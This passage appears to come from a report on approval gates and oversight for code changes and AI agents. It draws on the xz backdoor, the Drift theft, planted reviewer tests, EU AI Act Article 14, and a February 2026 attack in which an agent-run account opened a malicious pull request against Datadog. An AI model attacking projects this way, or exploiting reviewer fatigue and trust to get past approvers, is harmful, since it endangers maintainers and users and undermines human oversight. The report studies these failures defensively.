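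Lily doesn't use the author's identity to assess a change, so a good reputation doesn't help an attacker get past it. Reputation can still matter when a maintainer reviews an alarm. If a distribution checked 10,000 releases and one had a backdoor, it would get about 430 false alarms. Lily narrows each alarm down to a few lines, but a maintainer who has dismissed hundreds may accept a trusted contributor's explanation for the one caused by the backdoor. Packagers relied on Jia Tan's explanation in the same way when their tools reported memory errors in xz.

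### Making approvals wait

A delay gives other people time to cancel a bad approval before it takes effect. It is most useful when an attacker has deceived a gatekeeper.

If Drift had kept its delay, anyone checking a public ledger could have seen the attackers trying to become administrators perhaps 24 to 72 hours before they could use those powers.

No study seems to have measured how often delays prevent thefts. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that someone recognises the request as false. The chance of discovery is then 71% with a 24-hour delay and 98% with a 72-hour delay. If nobody is watching, the chance is zero however long the delay. Whoever notices must also be able to cancel the request.

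A delay helps only if someone can notice the problem before the delay ends. A stranger becoming Drift's administrator would have looked wrong immediately, but the xz backdoor was public for 33 days before Freund reported it, so a three-day delay would not have helped. The longer wait before wider release did help.

An expiry date on approvals would have protected Drift less well, because the attackers needed only three days to replace the first set they lost.

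A delay also holds up urgent repairs, so organisations tend to want an emergency exception, and a trusted partner is well placed to ask for it. Someone must also be able to change the length of the delay, so an attacker can try to win that person's trust first.

### Planted tests

Airports test their screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. Managers get a detection rate, and screeners don't go for months without seeing a target. It is hard to establish how much this improves the detection of real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through. Nobody has measured how such tests affect people who approve AI agents' actions.

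Laboratory research gives some reason to expect that planting fake harmful requests would help reviewers catch real ones, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. However, this may require many planted requests. If one in 1,000 real requests is harmful, a company would have to add about 110 planted ones for every 1,000 real requests to raise the harmful share to 10%. Reviewers would then spend a tenth of their effort on planted requests, and in one of the laboratory experiments people still found only 40% of targets when targets were that common.

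Planted tests are more clearly useful for measuring attention. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests has a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten tests, while one who has slipped to 60% has an 83% chance. The vendor in Anthropic's study tested people safely at the command prompt by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the planted command ran nothing dangerous. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study doesn't show whether regular tests would have improved their performance. In the Python experiment described earlier, people caught more defects after learning how they had done, which suggests feedback is an important part of any such scheme.

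To detect slow capture, a company would have to submit some tests under the name of a contributor the reviewer trusts, with that contributor's agreement. This is riskier at a merge gate, where a deliberate flaw could reach users if the organisers forgot to remove the flaw. Volunteers may also resent being tricked by their own project. A co-maintainer who knows about the tests could warn a friend, or wait until the tests are over.

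### Vetting newcomers and restricting AI contributions

A project can also try to keep an attacker from becoming a gatekeeper by verifying a newcomer's identity, asking an established contributor to vouch for them, or allowing them to make only small changes at first.

No one knows how many attackers such rules stop, and the cases give little reason to rely on them against patient attackers. The people who deceived Drift would probably have passed such checks, and by the end of 2022 Collin would presumably have vouched for Jia Tan. A vouching system also makes every established contributor a gatekeeper whom an attacker can befriend.

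Vouching rules keep out more honest newcomers than attackers. Suppose 1,000 people want to contribute and ten are hostile. A rule that deters 80% of the hostile ones and 30% of the others keeps out eight attackers and 297 honest people, about 37 for each attacker. The remaining two attackers are probably the most patient. Some of the excluded honest people might have become the second reviewers that small projects lack.

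Rules on AI contributions are even easier for dishonest people to ignore. Requiring contributors to disclose their use of agents helps maintainers judge how much effort a track record represents. But in the infrastructure study described earlier, maintainers were less likely to merge disclosed agent work than undisclosed work, so disclosure may put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Dishonest contributors can also ignore a ban, although it may still reduce the number of low-quality submissions. Limiting the number of pull requests from each new account is easier to enforce, but it would hardly have slowed Kai Gritun, which sent only about one to each project.

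### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely.

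The article requires a form of two-person approval when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some police and border uses can be exempt. Requiring separate confirmation prevents one approver from just copying the other, but both may still trust the same system.

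*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes that the Act lists in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the applicable date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

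Nobody can yet measure the law's effect. Most of the approval gates described so far will probably fall outside Article 14, since writing code doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. The article also requires only that people be able to oversee a system, not that they catch a certain share of its mistakes. A provider could supply a good stop button that the overseer is too tired or too trusting to press.

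### Better approval or technical limits

Some people want to strengthen human approval, while others would rather limit what an agent can do so that safety doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Mitchell and colleagues favour stronger approval. They argue that developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, so somebody has to judge an agent's behaviour while it works. They want developers to add pauses at important moments and help people follow what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and keep their skills up. The paper doesn't measure how much these steps would improve approval.

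An attack on the software company Datadog supports the case for technical limits. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how an agent-run account called hackerbot-claw opened a malicious pull request on one of the company's public projects in February 2026. The attack targeted an automated job that processed pull requests before anybody approved them. Datadog's AI reviewer raised an alarm 33 seconds after the pull request opened, but the first malicious command had run and failed 16 seconds before the alarm.

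A second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker pushed a harmless change to a new branch, a separate copy of the code. Company-wide rules prevented the attacker from altering the main code or approving a pull request, and no secrets leaked. These limits worked even though the attack moved faster than both the AI reviewer and the staff. The account had earned no trust, but a contributor with a long record would have faced the same limits unless someone had given them extra permissions.

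Many rules are hard to turn into technical limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code in plain language. It estimated that the product's built-in controls covered only 16.6% of them, and a check by human annotators suggested that this figure was too high. A control can block a particular file or command, but it can't enforce an instruction like "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

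Strict limits also interfere with ordinary work. *Parallax* (2026) tested a system that checks agents' actions before they run. The system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default settings but 18 at maximum security, mostly because a classifier flagged normal work as an attack. Users who lose that many legitimate actions have a strong reason to turn the protection off.

The evidence favours technical limits where someone can describe the harm in advance, such as an agent changing the main code directly. The evidence for limits is weaker where the same action can be right or wrong depending on its purpose, and a person or a classifier still has to judge those cases. Limits also require some human approval, because someone has to set them and decide on exceptions, and a patient attacker can try to win that person's trust. But these decisions are much rarer than requests to run a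 command, so an organisation can have two people with no ties to the requester examine each one closely.
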